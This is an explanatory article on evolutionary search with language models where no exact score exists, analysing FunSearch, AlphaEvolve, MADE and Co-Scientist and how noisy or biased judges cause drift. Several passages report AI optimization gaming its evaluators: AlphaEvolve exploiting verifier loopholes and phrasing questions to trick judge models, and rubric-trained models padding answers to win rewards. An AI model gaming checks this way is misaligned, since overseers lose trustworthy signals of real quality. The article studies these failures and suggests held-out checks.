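# Evolutionary search with language models when no exact score exists

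## How evaluator-driven search works and what it loses without an exact score

Evolutionary search solves problems by trial and selection. A computer keeps a collection of candidate solutions, makes altered copies, measures how good each copy is, and uses the better ones as the starting point for the next batch. Older versions altered candidates more or less at random, so most changes broke something. Since about 2022, researchers have given that job to large language models, which can rewrite a program or a paragraph so that the new version still makes sense.

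The best-known systems of this kind search over computer programs and depend on an *exact verifier*, a program that determines without judgement whether or how well a candidate meets the goal. If the task is to pack boxes into a lorry, the verifier checks that no two boxes overlap and counts the boxes. Nobody knows how to write such a program for a research idea, a proof in ordinary prose or the layout of a web page. People have applied the same search to these anyway, using a *substitute evaluator* (a language model, a tournament, a checklist or a person) to score candidates. The search will then raise the substitute's score, but showing that the ideas, proofs and pages also improve requires separate evidence.

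### The loop, step by step

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, shows the loop in its plainest form. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried it on the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points on a grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three of the points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). The aim is to find the largest one. The search went like this:

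1. A person writes an evaluation function and a starting program. For cap sets the function takes a set of points, checks the no-line rule, and returns the number of points, or nothing at all if the set breaks the rule. The starting program can be trivial. Here it gave every point the same priority, inside a fixed skeleton that adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line.
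2. The system stores programs and their scores in a database, which is the population. FunSearch splits the population into "islands" that evolve separately, so that one early success cannot crowd out every other approach. From time to time it clears the worse half of the islands and restocks them from the survivors.
3. The system draws two programs from one island, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt in order of score. A language model, the *generator*, writes the next version in the series.
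4. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it. Programs that crash, run too long or return something invalid go in the bin.
5. The rest join the database, and the loop returns to step 3.

After about a million samples from the generator, FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The previous record was 496.

Very little of this depends on the language model knowing mathematics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that it made much use of the problem's context, and they describe it as a source of varied programs with the occasional interesting idea. The rest of the progress came from selecting among those programs. The generator can be wrong nearly all the time because the evaluator takes little compute and scores programs without error, so it can reliably pick out one excellent guess among a million.

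AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea on a larger scale. FunSearch evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of code, needs thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating one candidate. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications; the previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call the automated metric both a key advantage and a limitation, since it puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of scope. They therefore worked on mathematics, computer science and the engineering of Google's own systems. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls its range of problems "remarkably narrow", even within mathematically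 oriented AI.

### A score has to guide as well as judge

FunSearch needs more than an exact score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that it works well on problems that have an efficient evaluator, a "rich" score that measures how much better one candidate is than another, and a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. They place theorem proving outside this scope because it is unclear how to provide a rich enough signal. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so its result doesn't show which failed attempt came closest.

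*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, one of which asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Scoring an arrangement by the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting the touching cylinders, presumably because near misses then got partial credit. Part of the appeal of using a language model as the evaluator is that it can always give a score. If it gives a broken proof four out of ten and a slightly less broken one five, the search can favor the second, but favoring higher scores may not lead to a correct proof.

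AlphaEvolve can use a language model for part of its scoring. Some desirable properties are hard to write into an evaluation function, and Novikov and colleagues give a program's simplicity as an example. Users can have a separate language-model call grade such a property, then use the grade as another score to steer the search or to discard candidates that fail the criterion. This grading is optional and supplements a score that comes from running the code.

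Google's current advice to customers is stricter. AlphaEvolve is generally available on Google's cloud platform, as InfoQ (2026) reported in July, and Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to compute the score in their own code, "never by the LLM, and never by a person". The page adds that AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem if a person must judge each solution. The objection to a raw model rubric (a list of criteria that a language model grades against) is that it is slow and noisy, and that the search will quickly "reward-hack" it by finding ways to get the score without doing the task. A companion page, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, repeats the instruction and suggests giving partial credit so that the score reflects gradual improvement. For example, a program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8.

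For subjective goals, Google Cloud has a workaround it calls conjoint analysis. The user generates pairs of outputs, a domain expert picks the better one in each pair, and a logistic regression fitted to those choices becomes the score. The formula encodes the expert's taste and always gives the same candidate the same score. This solves part of the problem, but how much depends on what kind of error the expert and the formula make.

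### Why ideas, proofs and designs have no exact verifier

A research idea is good if it turns out to be true or useful, or if it opens up a line of work, and nobody knows whether it will until someone does the research. That takes months, while the search loop needs a score in minutes (Google Cloud suggests about ten minutes per candidate). The result can also mislead, since a badly run experiment can make a good idea look bad. Some qualities of a good idea, such as whether it matters, remain a judgement even after the results are in.

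A written proof is either correct or incorrect, and proof assistants such as Lean can check it mechanically once someone has written it in a formal language. That translation can be difficult. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets containing a line in every direction, and then used a second AI system, Deep Think, to write proofs about the sets it produced. In three dimensions, a third system, AlphaProof, could translate the proof into Lean. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand, as they did the five-dimensional one. Anyone sorting through thousands of prose proofs has no such team and must rely on a *natural-language verifier*, a language model that reads a proof and returns a possibly mistaken verdict on whether it is correct.

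When the task is to design a web page, a program can measure how fast the page loads or whether the text stands out from its background. Much of the rest of the design's quality depends on how people react: whether they find the button, trust the page, and like looking at it. A person's opinion is therefore much closer to the goal than it is for a proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on what readers think of it. But one person asked once is still a poor sample of everyone who will use the page.

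### Four things that can stand in for the score

The easiest substitute for an exact score is a *judge*, a language model prompted to score or compare candidates. The simplest prompt is something like "Rate this research proposal from 1 to 10." A judge can rate anything that fits in its prompt within seconds, but it may give the same candidate a different score the second time.

A checklist breaks the large question of whether a candidate is good into many small ones. For a proof, the checklist might include whether it defines every symbol, covers the case n = 0, and uses each hypothesis. Code can check some items and a judge can check the others. Small questions are easier to answer consistently, and the share of items that pass gives the search a graded score, so it can detect partial improvements. But a candidate can pass every item and still be bad in a way the checklist doesn't cover,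 and a search that tries thousands of candidates is likely to produce one like that.

In a tournament, the judge makes *pairwise comparisons*, deciding which of two candidates is better instead of scoring each one. The system turns the wins and losses into a ranking, often with Elo ratings like those used in chess. Comparing two candidates is usually easier than scoring them, but the ranking is only relative, so the top candidate can still be worthless.

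Finally, a person can score the candidates. People can bring knowledge and taste that no prompt contains, and in design their judgment is nearly the standard itself. But they are slow. At one minute per candidate, the million samples of the FunSearch runs would take one full-time reviewer about eight years. So systems with a person in the loop either search far fewer candidates or, as in Google Cloud's recipe, train a formula on a limited number of human choices and use it for scoring.

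### Noise and bias

These substitutes all make two kinds of error. *Noise* changes from one judgement to the next. A judge that rates the same proposal five times may return 6, 7, 6, 8 and 6. Averaging more ratings reduces noise. *Bias* stays the same on repetition, so averaging does not remove it. For example, a judge may consistently overrate proposals that sound confident.

A judge's bias harms a search only when it differs between candidates, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, a judge that adds two points to long answers can rank them above better short ones.

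A simple model shows how much each kind of error costs. Suppose the score of a candidate is its true quality plus a bias plus noise, with the three independent of one another and each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution across candidates. Call their standard deviations q, b and e. Average m judgements per candidate, and the noise shrinks to a variance of e²/m. Now draw n candidates and keep the one with the best score. The expected true quality of that winner, measured from the average candidate, is

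M(n) · q² / √(q² + b² + e²/m)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

The square root in the formula is the standard deviation of the scores, s. The best of n scores is on average M(n)·s above the mean. When quality, bias and noise are normally distributed, each point of score above the mean contains on average q²/s² points of quality, and the rest is bias and noise. Multiplying M(n)·s by q²/s² gives the formula, M(n)·q²/s.

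M(n) has no exact formula but is easy to compute numerically. *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (Grossmann, 2022) gives 3.241436 for a thousand draws. With n = 1,000 and q = b = e = 1, so that quality, bias and noise all vary equally, the winner looks like this.

| Evaluator | Winner's score | True quality | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 5.61 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
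| Average of 10 judgements | 4.70 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited judgements | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |
| Perfect score | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the number of judgements from one to ten raises the result from 1.87 to 2.24. Further judgements add almost nothing, because ten already remove most of the noise and more don't reduce the bias. Even with unlimited judgements, the search gains almost a third less than it would with a perfect score. The first column shows that the worst evaluator gives its winner the highest score, so ranking the four runs by their top scores would put them in exactly the reverse order.

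More candidates help in this model, but M(n) grows very slowly. It reaches only about 6.45 at ten billion draws, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares methods for computing M(n). By one of the page's approximations, a search with a bias of 1 and no noise would need roughly a quarter of a million candidates to match what a perfect score gets from a thousand. Reducing the bias works better. With b = 0.5 and ten judgements per candidate, a thousand candidates give an expected quality of 2.79, well above the earlier ceiling of 2.29.

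Google Cloud's conjoint recipe scores candidates with a fixed formula, which has no noise of its own, so e drops to zero. But b still includes any expert preference that differs from the goal, along with anything the regression failed to capture, so the recipe helps with a noisy evaluator but not a biased one.

In this model, selecting on an imperfect score still beats not selecting. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* discusses this kind of one-shot selection, called best-of-n sampling, and reports that keeping the best of just four answers from WebGPT, a web-browsing question-answerer, significantly improved how people rated the results. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it.) The model's assumption of normal distributions matters, though. If bias has a much fatter tail than quality, so that a few candidates score far above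 their quality, then the very top scores consist almost entirely of bias, and searching harder can leave the winner no better than an average candidate.

### What repeated rounds add

The formula describes a single round of candidates drawn without feedback. An evolutionary loop then uses the winner to generate new candidates.

If the judge overrates proposals that sound confident, the winner of the first round is likely to be both better and more confident than average. The generator then rewrites that winner, so the new versions start from its tone as well as its substance. Some come out even more confident, which gives them an advantage in the next round. AlphaEvolve's prompts also show the generator earlier programs with their scores. This feedback is useful when the score is exact, but with a biased judge the generator can also learn from it what the judge rewards.

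The size of this problem depends on whether quality or bias is easier to change. Improving a research idea is much harder than improving its tone. Suppose a generator's rewrites vary ten times as much in bias as in quality (q = 0.1, b = 1, no noise), and each round produces a thousand rewrites of the last winner and keeps the one with the highest score. After ten rounds, the score has risen by about 32.6 points, of which only 0.3 come from quality.

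*Drift* is this gradual movement of candidates, over rounds of search, towards what the evaluator rewards and away from the goal. At its extreme it becomes *empty optimization*, in which the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not improve. The ten-round example understates the possible harm, because quality there never falls. Search can make candidates worse when features that the evaluator wrongly favours displace good ones, as when confident padding replaces the one paragraph that explained the method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an experiment in which one fixed model stood in for human judgement and a second was trained to imitate it, to measure how optimizing too hard against the imitation can lower the true score.

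Splitting the population into islands doesn't protect against any of this. Islands keep the search from settling too early on one kind of candidate, but if the same judge scores every island, they all drift separately towards whatever that judge rewards.

Evaluators made of ordinary code can also be gamed. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up. In some cases the verifier approximated a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, by checking it at a finite number of points, and the search found functions that passed the check without meeting the condition. In two side experiments, the researchers used cheap language models to answer questions inside the evaluation, and the search found ways of phrasing the questions that tricked those models. InfoQ gives the example of fast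 code with subtle errors that the tests miss. A deterministic evaluator has no noise, but it is still biased wherever its tests don't match the goal. A programmer who finds such a gap can usually close it by checking more points or adding a test, but nobody has a comparable repair for the taste of a language-model judge.

A *held-out check* tests the winners with a measure of quality that the search cannot select on. For example, a panel of experts can read the first and last generations without knowing which is which. For machine-learning tasks, Google Cloud advises users to re-validate the winners on data that played no part in the search. It also says that many deployments use a method that takes few resources to drive the search and a more resource-intensive one to confirm the result. The check works only if its results don't feed back into the search. If a team reruns its search until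 the experts approve, the experts become part of the evaluator, and the search can select for their biases too.

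## Evolving programs and text against a checklist graded by a language model

A checklist is the substitute evaluator most like a set of software tests, because it scores a candidate by the share of items the candidate passes. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution), an evolutionary loop based on this idea. They argue that a judge becomes consistent enough to guide a search if it answers many small questions instead of one vague one, and that evolution could then optimize for any quality people can describe.

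### One round of MADE

MADE uses language models for three jobs. The first model splits the user's request into yes-or-no requirements, so "Is this chart good?" becomes questions such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" A generator then writes the candidates, and a judge marks each requirement 1 or 0 and explains what went wrong. A candidate's fitness is the fraction of requirements it meets.

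Zhao and colleagues kept four candidates at a time and ran up to three rounds after the first batch. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, generated the candidates, and the more powerful GPT-4o judged them. In each round, the system copied the best candidates unchanged into the next population, and the generator rewrote the top two to fill the remaining places. The search stopped early if a candidate met every requirement. It produced at most thirteen candidates per request (four at the start and up to three in each round), while FunSearch drew about a million for the cap set problem.

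One of their examples is a chart with three panels showing the true solution of an equation, a model's prediction, and the error. An early version drew each panel as scattered dots, and the final version drew smooth heatmaps. An invented checklist shows how such a candidate would go through a round.

Suppose the list has five items: the chart has three panels, each panel has a title, each has a colour scale, the axes match, and the fields appear as continuous surfaces. The system runs the candidate's code to get an image, and would discard the candidate if the code crashed. The judge marks the first four items as met and the fifth as failed, so the fitness is 0.8, and writes a comment that the fields look like loose points. The other three candidates score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the 0.8 candidate survives and becomes a parent. The generator receives its code and the judge's comment, and replaces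 the scatter command with one that interpolates between points. If the new chart meets all five items, the search ends. If the rewrite fixes the surfaces but loses the titles, parent and child tie at 0.8 despite having different faults. Such ties are likely because a five-item list allows only six scores.

The written comments help. When Zhao and colleagues removed them on a chart-drawing benchmark and passed the generator only the numeric score, the average fell from 59.85 to 54.30 out of 100. A single attempt by a comparison model scored 46.20, so the loop kept about 8 of its 13.65 points of improvement without comments. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error, so this split is rough.

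### Where the checklist comes from

The search can only select for what is on the checklist. Zhao and colleagues name the models they used as generator and judge but not the one that wrote the checklists. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, measured how much the checklist matters. They used checklists in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise a score. They chose requests with constraints that ordinary code can check, such as length limits and banned words, so they could use an exact verifier as a held-out check.

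The prompt asks a language model for an exhaustive set of yes/no questions whose answers are all "yes" only if the response is completely correct. It tells the model to include only essential questions and to put the most important first. Most lists had five to eight items. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a good list has one question for each constraint. "Is the response engaging?" is a bad item because the user never asked for that. A question that combines Paris with the number of bullets is also bad, since a "no" doesn't show which constraint the response failed.

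With the judge held fixed, the model's score on IFEval (a benchmark of instructions that code can check) depended heavily on where its training checklists came from. The untrained model scored 73.89%. Training raised the score to 75.07% with checklists the untrained model had written, 82.41% with checklists from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and 85.90% with the true constraints.

### Results on four benchmarks

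| Benchmark | Task | Comparison | MADE | Source of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI | Small AI software projects | 39.89% of requirements met (GPT-Pilot) | 61.92% | Not stated |
| BigGen | Text tasks covering nine abilities | 4.28 out of 5 (GPT-4.1 nano, one attempt) | 4.90 | MADE's judge |
| InfoBench, hard set | Instructions with several constraints | 72% met every constraint (GPT-4.1 nano, one attempt) | 95% | Not stated |
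| MatPlotBench | Charts drawn with code | 46.20 out of 100 (GPT-4.1 mini, one attempt) | 59.85 | MADE's judge, using a reference image |

BigGen is the weakest evidence, because the same judge, GPT-4o, guided the search and gave the final score. The score rose for all nine abilities, most for multilingual tasks (3.96 to 4.99) and tool use (3.81 to 4.77). Zhao and colleagues conclude that evolution brings out abilities the base model already had. But any quirk of GPT-4o that influenced selection would also have raised the final score, so the score could have risen without the responses getting better.

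The MatPlotBench score is partly independent of the search. The search selects on requirements taken from the request, while the final score measures similarity to a reference chart, which is not used in selection as the paper describes it. The same judge does both, though, so its biases can still carry over. The stated generator for all experiments is GPT-4.1 nano, but the baseline is GPT-4.1 mini, a larger model. If nano did draw MADE's charts, the improvement is more impressive than it looks. However, MADE cost 17 times as much as the single attempt and took 11 times as long. A fairer comparison would have the judge pick the best of thirteen separate attempts.

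The paper doesn't make clear whether the final grader on InfoBench was the same model as the judge. Longer answers don't explain the gain, since the average length on the hard set fell from 2,025 characters to 1,987. Evolution may not explain it either. MADE used about 4.6 times as many output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes) as a single attempt on InfoBench, compared with 13.8 times on MatPlotBench. Four candidates should use about four times as many tokens as one, so the search probably stopped at or soon after the first batch for most instructions. If each attempt had an independent 72% chance of passing and the judge made no mistakes, at least one of four would pass 99.4% of the time. Real attempts at the same instruction tend to fail together, so 95% is about what one might expect from writing four answers and keeping a good one.

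### DevAI in whole projects

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced DevAI, a set of 55 projects with 365 requirements. Some requirements depend on others. For example, a program can't plot its results properly if it never loaded the data. The strict measure counts a requirement only if its prerequisites are also met. On that measure, the best candidates in MADE's first batch met 48.49% of the requirements (about 177), and the final ones met 61.92% (about 226).

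The share of projects solved completely, however, fell from 3.64% (two of 55) to 1.82% (one), while GPT-Pilot, an open-source coding system, solved 5.45% (three). One success in 55 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 10%, and three successes with a rate from about 1% to 15%. These differences are too small to conclude that the search made complete solutions rarer or that GPT-Pilot is better at finishing projects. But all of these systems nearly always left something undone, which isn't apparent from the 61.92% average.

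The drop from two to one is also strange because MADE stops when a candidate meets every requirement and copies its best candidates forward unchanged, so it shouldn't be able to lose a solved project. Perhaps the final grading used a different checklist or grader from the one inside the loop, which would make the score more independent. The judge may also have marked the same project differently the second time, or the two columns may come from separate runs.

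A bigger problem is that the baseline figures match, to the last digit, results that Zhuge and colleagues published in 2024 using their own AI judge, an agent that opens and reads the project files. So the 39.89% and 61.92% may come from different graders as well as different systems. Zhuge and colleagues also had three human experts grade the same outputs and argue until they agreed, which took 86.5 hours. The experts found that GPT-Pilot met 28.96% of requirements and solved one project, whereas the AI judge had credited it with 39.89% and three projects. For OpenHands, another coding system, the AI judge's score was slightly too low, at 26.50% against the experts' 28.68%.

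The experts rated the two systems about level, but the AI judge put GPT-Pilot 13 points ahead, a gap as large as the total gain from MADE's three rounds of search. The judge may have scored GPT-Pilot higher for writing more code, nearly three times as much per project as OpenHands, though two systems are too few to tell. A plain language-model judge without the file-reading tools agreed with the experts on 65% of GPT-Pilot's requirements, compared with 84% for the agent.

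### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

To show that their judge is reliable, Zhao and colleagues had it score the same charts several times. In one test they raised its temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and in another they rescaled the images and added visual noise. They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between charts rather than between repeated scores of the same chart. An ICC of 1 means that repeats always agree. The ICC for a single score was 0.895 in the temperature test and 0.933 in the image test.

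Averaging k repeats raises a single-run ICC of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Ten repeats raise 0.895 to 0.988, and five raise 0.933 to 0.986, matching the paper's averaged figures. This judge's scores have little noise, and averaging a few repeats removes most of it.

The ICC can't detect bias. In terms of the earlier model, with q, b and e as the spreads of quality, bias and noise, it equals

(q² + b²) / (q² + b² + e²)

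Bias appears alongside quality in the numerator because both make one chart's score consistently different from another's. A judge that scored charts only by counting colours would have a perfect ICC of 1. Measuring the bias b requires an outside standard, such as the experts who graded DevAI. Agreement with such a standard can also drop beyond the cases used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

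The ICC also depends on how varied the charts are. If the scores in the temperature test had been half as spread out, with the same noise, the ICC would have fallen from 0.895 to about 0.68. Candidates late in a search are often closely related, so the judge would probably rank them less reliably than an ICC of 0.895 would indicate. Zhao and colleagues also report that the judge's scores varied more for poor charts than for good ones. However, the reported correlations and p-values imply a sample of only 15 charts, and the pattern was not statistically significant in the temperature test (p = 0.098).

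The paper doesn't include the same test for a judge that gives one overall score, so it is unclear whether the checklist made the judge stable.

### Checklists against overall scores

Work from 2026 does make that comparison, in reinforcement learning. It uses the same kind of scores as MADE but optimizes against them much more heavily. One of the experiments below trained on roughly 150,000 responses, and what a model learns on one request carries over to the next, while MADE starts afresh on each request with at most thirteen candidates.

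Dash and colleagues trained one model on the share of checklist items it passed and another on a single yes/no verdict about the whole response. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the checklist model scored higher on IFEval, 84.20% to 80.80%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the single-verdict model scored slightly higher, 85.58% to 85.00%. They explain this as a trade between noise and bias. If the judge's errors on K items are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1/(4K), so longer lists are less noisy. But the checklist reward is biased, because a response that meets two requirements out of three earns two thirds of the reward even though it fails the request. A better judge is less noisy, so the checklist has less of an advantage. IFEval also favours checklists because its instructions consist of separate constraints.

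Medical advice is harder to divide into checklist items. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical checklists and then scored it on physician-written criteria not used in training. A language model applied those criteria, so no clinician read the answers.

| Training reward | Checklist-style score | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
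| Sum of separately marked items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One score after reading the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Items grouped, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

The criteria had the same wording in all three trained versions. Adding up separate marks did the most damage because easy items can make up for a missed important one. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases to see how the summed reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. A version with answers 42% shorter scored about the same (27.1), so length alone doesn't explain the fall in score.

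MADE's fitness is also a plain average of separately marked items, so in principle it has the same weakness. How much that matters depends on the task. In creative and other writing, the same summed reward raised the held-out score by 16 points, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

The content of the checklists creates another problem, which a better judge doesn't fix. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked three leading language models to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with a strong judge. With the checklist, the three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded an answer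 for containing something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted material. Listing every way an answer could go wrong is much harder than listing what it should include.

A rising total score can also hide losses on parts of the checklist. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split checklist scores into separate dimensions of quality and found that some fell systematically as the total rose. To address this, they have responses compete on each dimension separately, so that a dimension with many items can't dominate the others.

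*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a fairly simple way to detect when a model is exploiting its judge. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses, and the gap between their scores is tracked. The stronger judge can also be wrong and may share some of the training judge's biases. MADE could use a similar held-out check on a few candidates per request, which people could do themselves on a benchmark as small as DevAI.

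## Ranking research hypotheses by tournament

A checklist suits goals that can be split into separate requirements, but a research hypothesis can be clear, testable and consistent with the literature and still not be worth a laboratory's time. Google's Co-Scientist instead ranks hypotheses by tournament. A language model compares them in pairs, and the results become Elo ratings (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). *Nature* published the revised paper on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026).

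A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language and gets back a ranked list of hypotheses with proposed experiments. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users never to let a language model compute the score, which would rule out this design. Google still offers it to researchers. Hypothesis Generation, a prototype in Google's *Gemini for Science*, uses the same kind of "idea tournament".

### The agents

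Co-Scientist divides the work among seven agents. Each has its own instructions, and some have tools such as web search. The experiments mostly used Gemini 2.0, which is now an old model. The Supervisor agent turns the scientist's goal into a list of criteria, keeps a queue of tasks and decides which agent works next. Unless the scientist asks for something else, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe.

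The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It can build on papers from the web, simulate a discussion among experts, or string together assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true. In one of the paper's running examples, the task is to find a cause of ALS, a fatal disease of the motor neurons. The agent proposed that stress chemically alters two proteins in the nuclear pore (the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell), that the altered proteins trap a third protein called TDP-43, and that this disrupts traffic through the pore.

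The Reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis, much as a journal referee would. It first does a quick review without web search and discards ideas that are clearly flawed or not new. In a fuller review, it searches the literature. In another, it splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one, so that a mistake in a minor assumption doesn't rule out the whole hypothesis. One criticism of the ALS hypothesis was that it didn't explain why motor neurons would be harmed more than other cells.

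The Ranking agent runs a tournament among the hypotheses that pass review. The Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the Evolution agent writes new ones based on the top-ranked ones. The Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and, at the end, writes the overview that the scientist reads.

### Matches and debates

A hundred hypotheses make 4,950 possible pairs, and each comparison takes at least one model call, so the Ranking agent has to choose which pairs to compare. It tends to match similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and top-ranked ones. New hypotheses therefore reach an appropriate rank quickly, and most of the comparisons serve to order the top hypotheses.

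Pairing similar ideas makes sense because a judge can compare two accounts of the same mechanism detail by detail. But if ideas about the nuclear pore are mostly matched with each other, and so are ideas about mitochondria, few matches connect the two groups. The best idea in a weak group can then end up with about the same rating as the best idea in a strong one.

Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single-turn comparison, while the leaders get a debate simulated by one model. The model receives the goal, the criteria, both hypotheses and a review of each, along with a prompt to simulate a panel of unbiased experts. The panel summarizes the two ideas, then asks questions and criticizes both for correctness, usefulness, detail and novelty, usually over three to five turns and never more than ten. It then names the better idea. The prompt for the single-turn comparison includes an instruction to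 ignore any numerical scores in the reviews. Scores from different reviews may not be comparable, which is also a good reason to rank hypotheses by tournament.

In one published debate, a panel of simulated experts compared the nuclear pore hypothesis with a more unusual one, that a cell's general response to stress triggers ALS rather than being a reaction to it. The panel chose the nuclear pore hypothesis because it was more focused, the experiments were standard, and the necessary antibodies were already on sale. One expert called the rival "high-risk, high-reward". The choice is reasonable for a laboratory that can run only one project, and the prompt allows only one idea to go ahead. But a judge that always reasons this way would keep ranking safe ideas above bold ones.

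Gottweis and colleagues found another bias by running 2,000 matches in both orders. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the simple prompt, favoured whichever hypothesis came second. The debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. The researchers also measured how often the judge picked the correct idea when one of the two was known to be right. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the debate did no better than the simple prompt on randomly chosen pairs, but clearly better on 1,800 pairs of highly rated ideas. So the debates are probably worth the extra computation where the system uses them.

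### Elo ratings

Every hypothesis enters the tournament with a rating of 1200. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, the standard Elo formula predicts A's score from the two ratings, R_A and R_B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating becomes

R_A + K · (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single result can move a rating. The example below uses K = 32, a common value in chess, which may not be the value that Co-Scientist uses.

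Suppose a new hypothesis rated 1200 meets one rated 1400. The 200-point difference gives 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, so the new hypothesis has an expected score of 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 0.24, which is roughly one win in four such matches. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and rises to 1224, while the other drops to 1376. If the higher-rated hypothesis wins, each rating changes by only about 8 points, because that result was expected.

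Every hypothesis starts at 1200 and matches only transfer points from one hypothesis to another, so the average stays at 1200 however good or bad the ideas are. A 1500 rating for a leukaemia hypothesis also can't be compared with a 1500 rating for an ALS hypothesis, because the two were never in the same pool. Higher ratings for later ideas mean that the same judge prefers them to the earlier ones.

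Luck can produce high ratings too. Suppose 320 equally good hypotheses each play five matches against opponents rated 1200, and the judge decides every match by tossing a coin. About ten of them will win all five and reach roughly 1273. Further matches would pull those ratings back towards 1200.

A hypothesis that wins three matches in four against opponents rated 1200 will settle at a rating of about 1391, whether it wins because it is right or because the judge favors its style.

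### How results shape the next generation

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses from the leading ones (the top five, in the published pseudocode). It may combine two, simplify one, fill gaps in the reasoning from the literature, or use several as inspiration for a deliberately different one. A bad rewrite of a good idea does little harm, because the agent never overwrites the originals and each new version enters with a rating of 1200 and has to win its own matches.

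The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and lists recurring criticisms, which the system adds to the other agents' prompts for the next round. In the ALS example, the advice was to name specific molecules and, when in doubt, to favour experiments that fit a reasonable time and budget. Most scientists would agree with this advice, but the list also describes to the generator what the judge rewards, so hypotheses could drift toward the judge's preferences. Gottweis and colleagues try to limit this by having the Generation agent use the feedback selectively.

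Traces of the process remain in the finished text. One proposal, for a leukaemia treatment called KIRA6, ends with a paragraph on how its wider choice of cell lines and its combination experiments address the feedback on the previous version. It also describes its rationale as "strong and detailed". That paragraph is of no use to a biologist but could well influence a judge.

The Evolution agent chooses its parents from the top of the Elo ranking, so the search selects on the rating, just as FunSearch selects on the size of a cap set. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the rating is not the direct target of optimization, which is true in the sense that nobody trains the model to raise it.

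### Do higher ratings mean better ideas?

The evidence that covers the most research goals is also the least independent. Gottweis and colleagues took 203 goals that people had given Co-Scientist by 3 February 2025, most of them in biomedicine. They divided each run into ten equal periods and recorded the highest rating and the average of the ten highest ratings in each. Both measures rose from the first period to the last without levelling off, which they take as a sign that the ideas improve with more computing time.

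The steady rise in ratings could mean that the ideas improved, but the same judge rated the early and late ideas, so the rise could also come from drift towards that judge's preferences.

Questions with known answers give a better test. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to test AI systems. Gottweis and colleagues treated each question in its hardest subset as a research goal, let Co-Scientist generate and rank answers, and grouped the answers into bands of 50 Elo points. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

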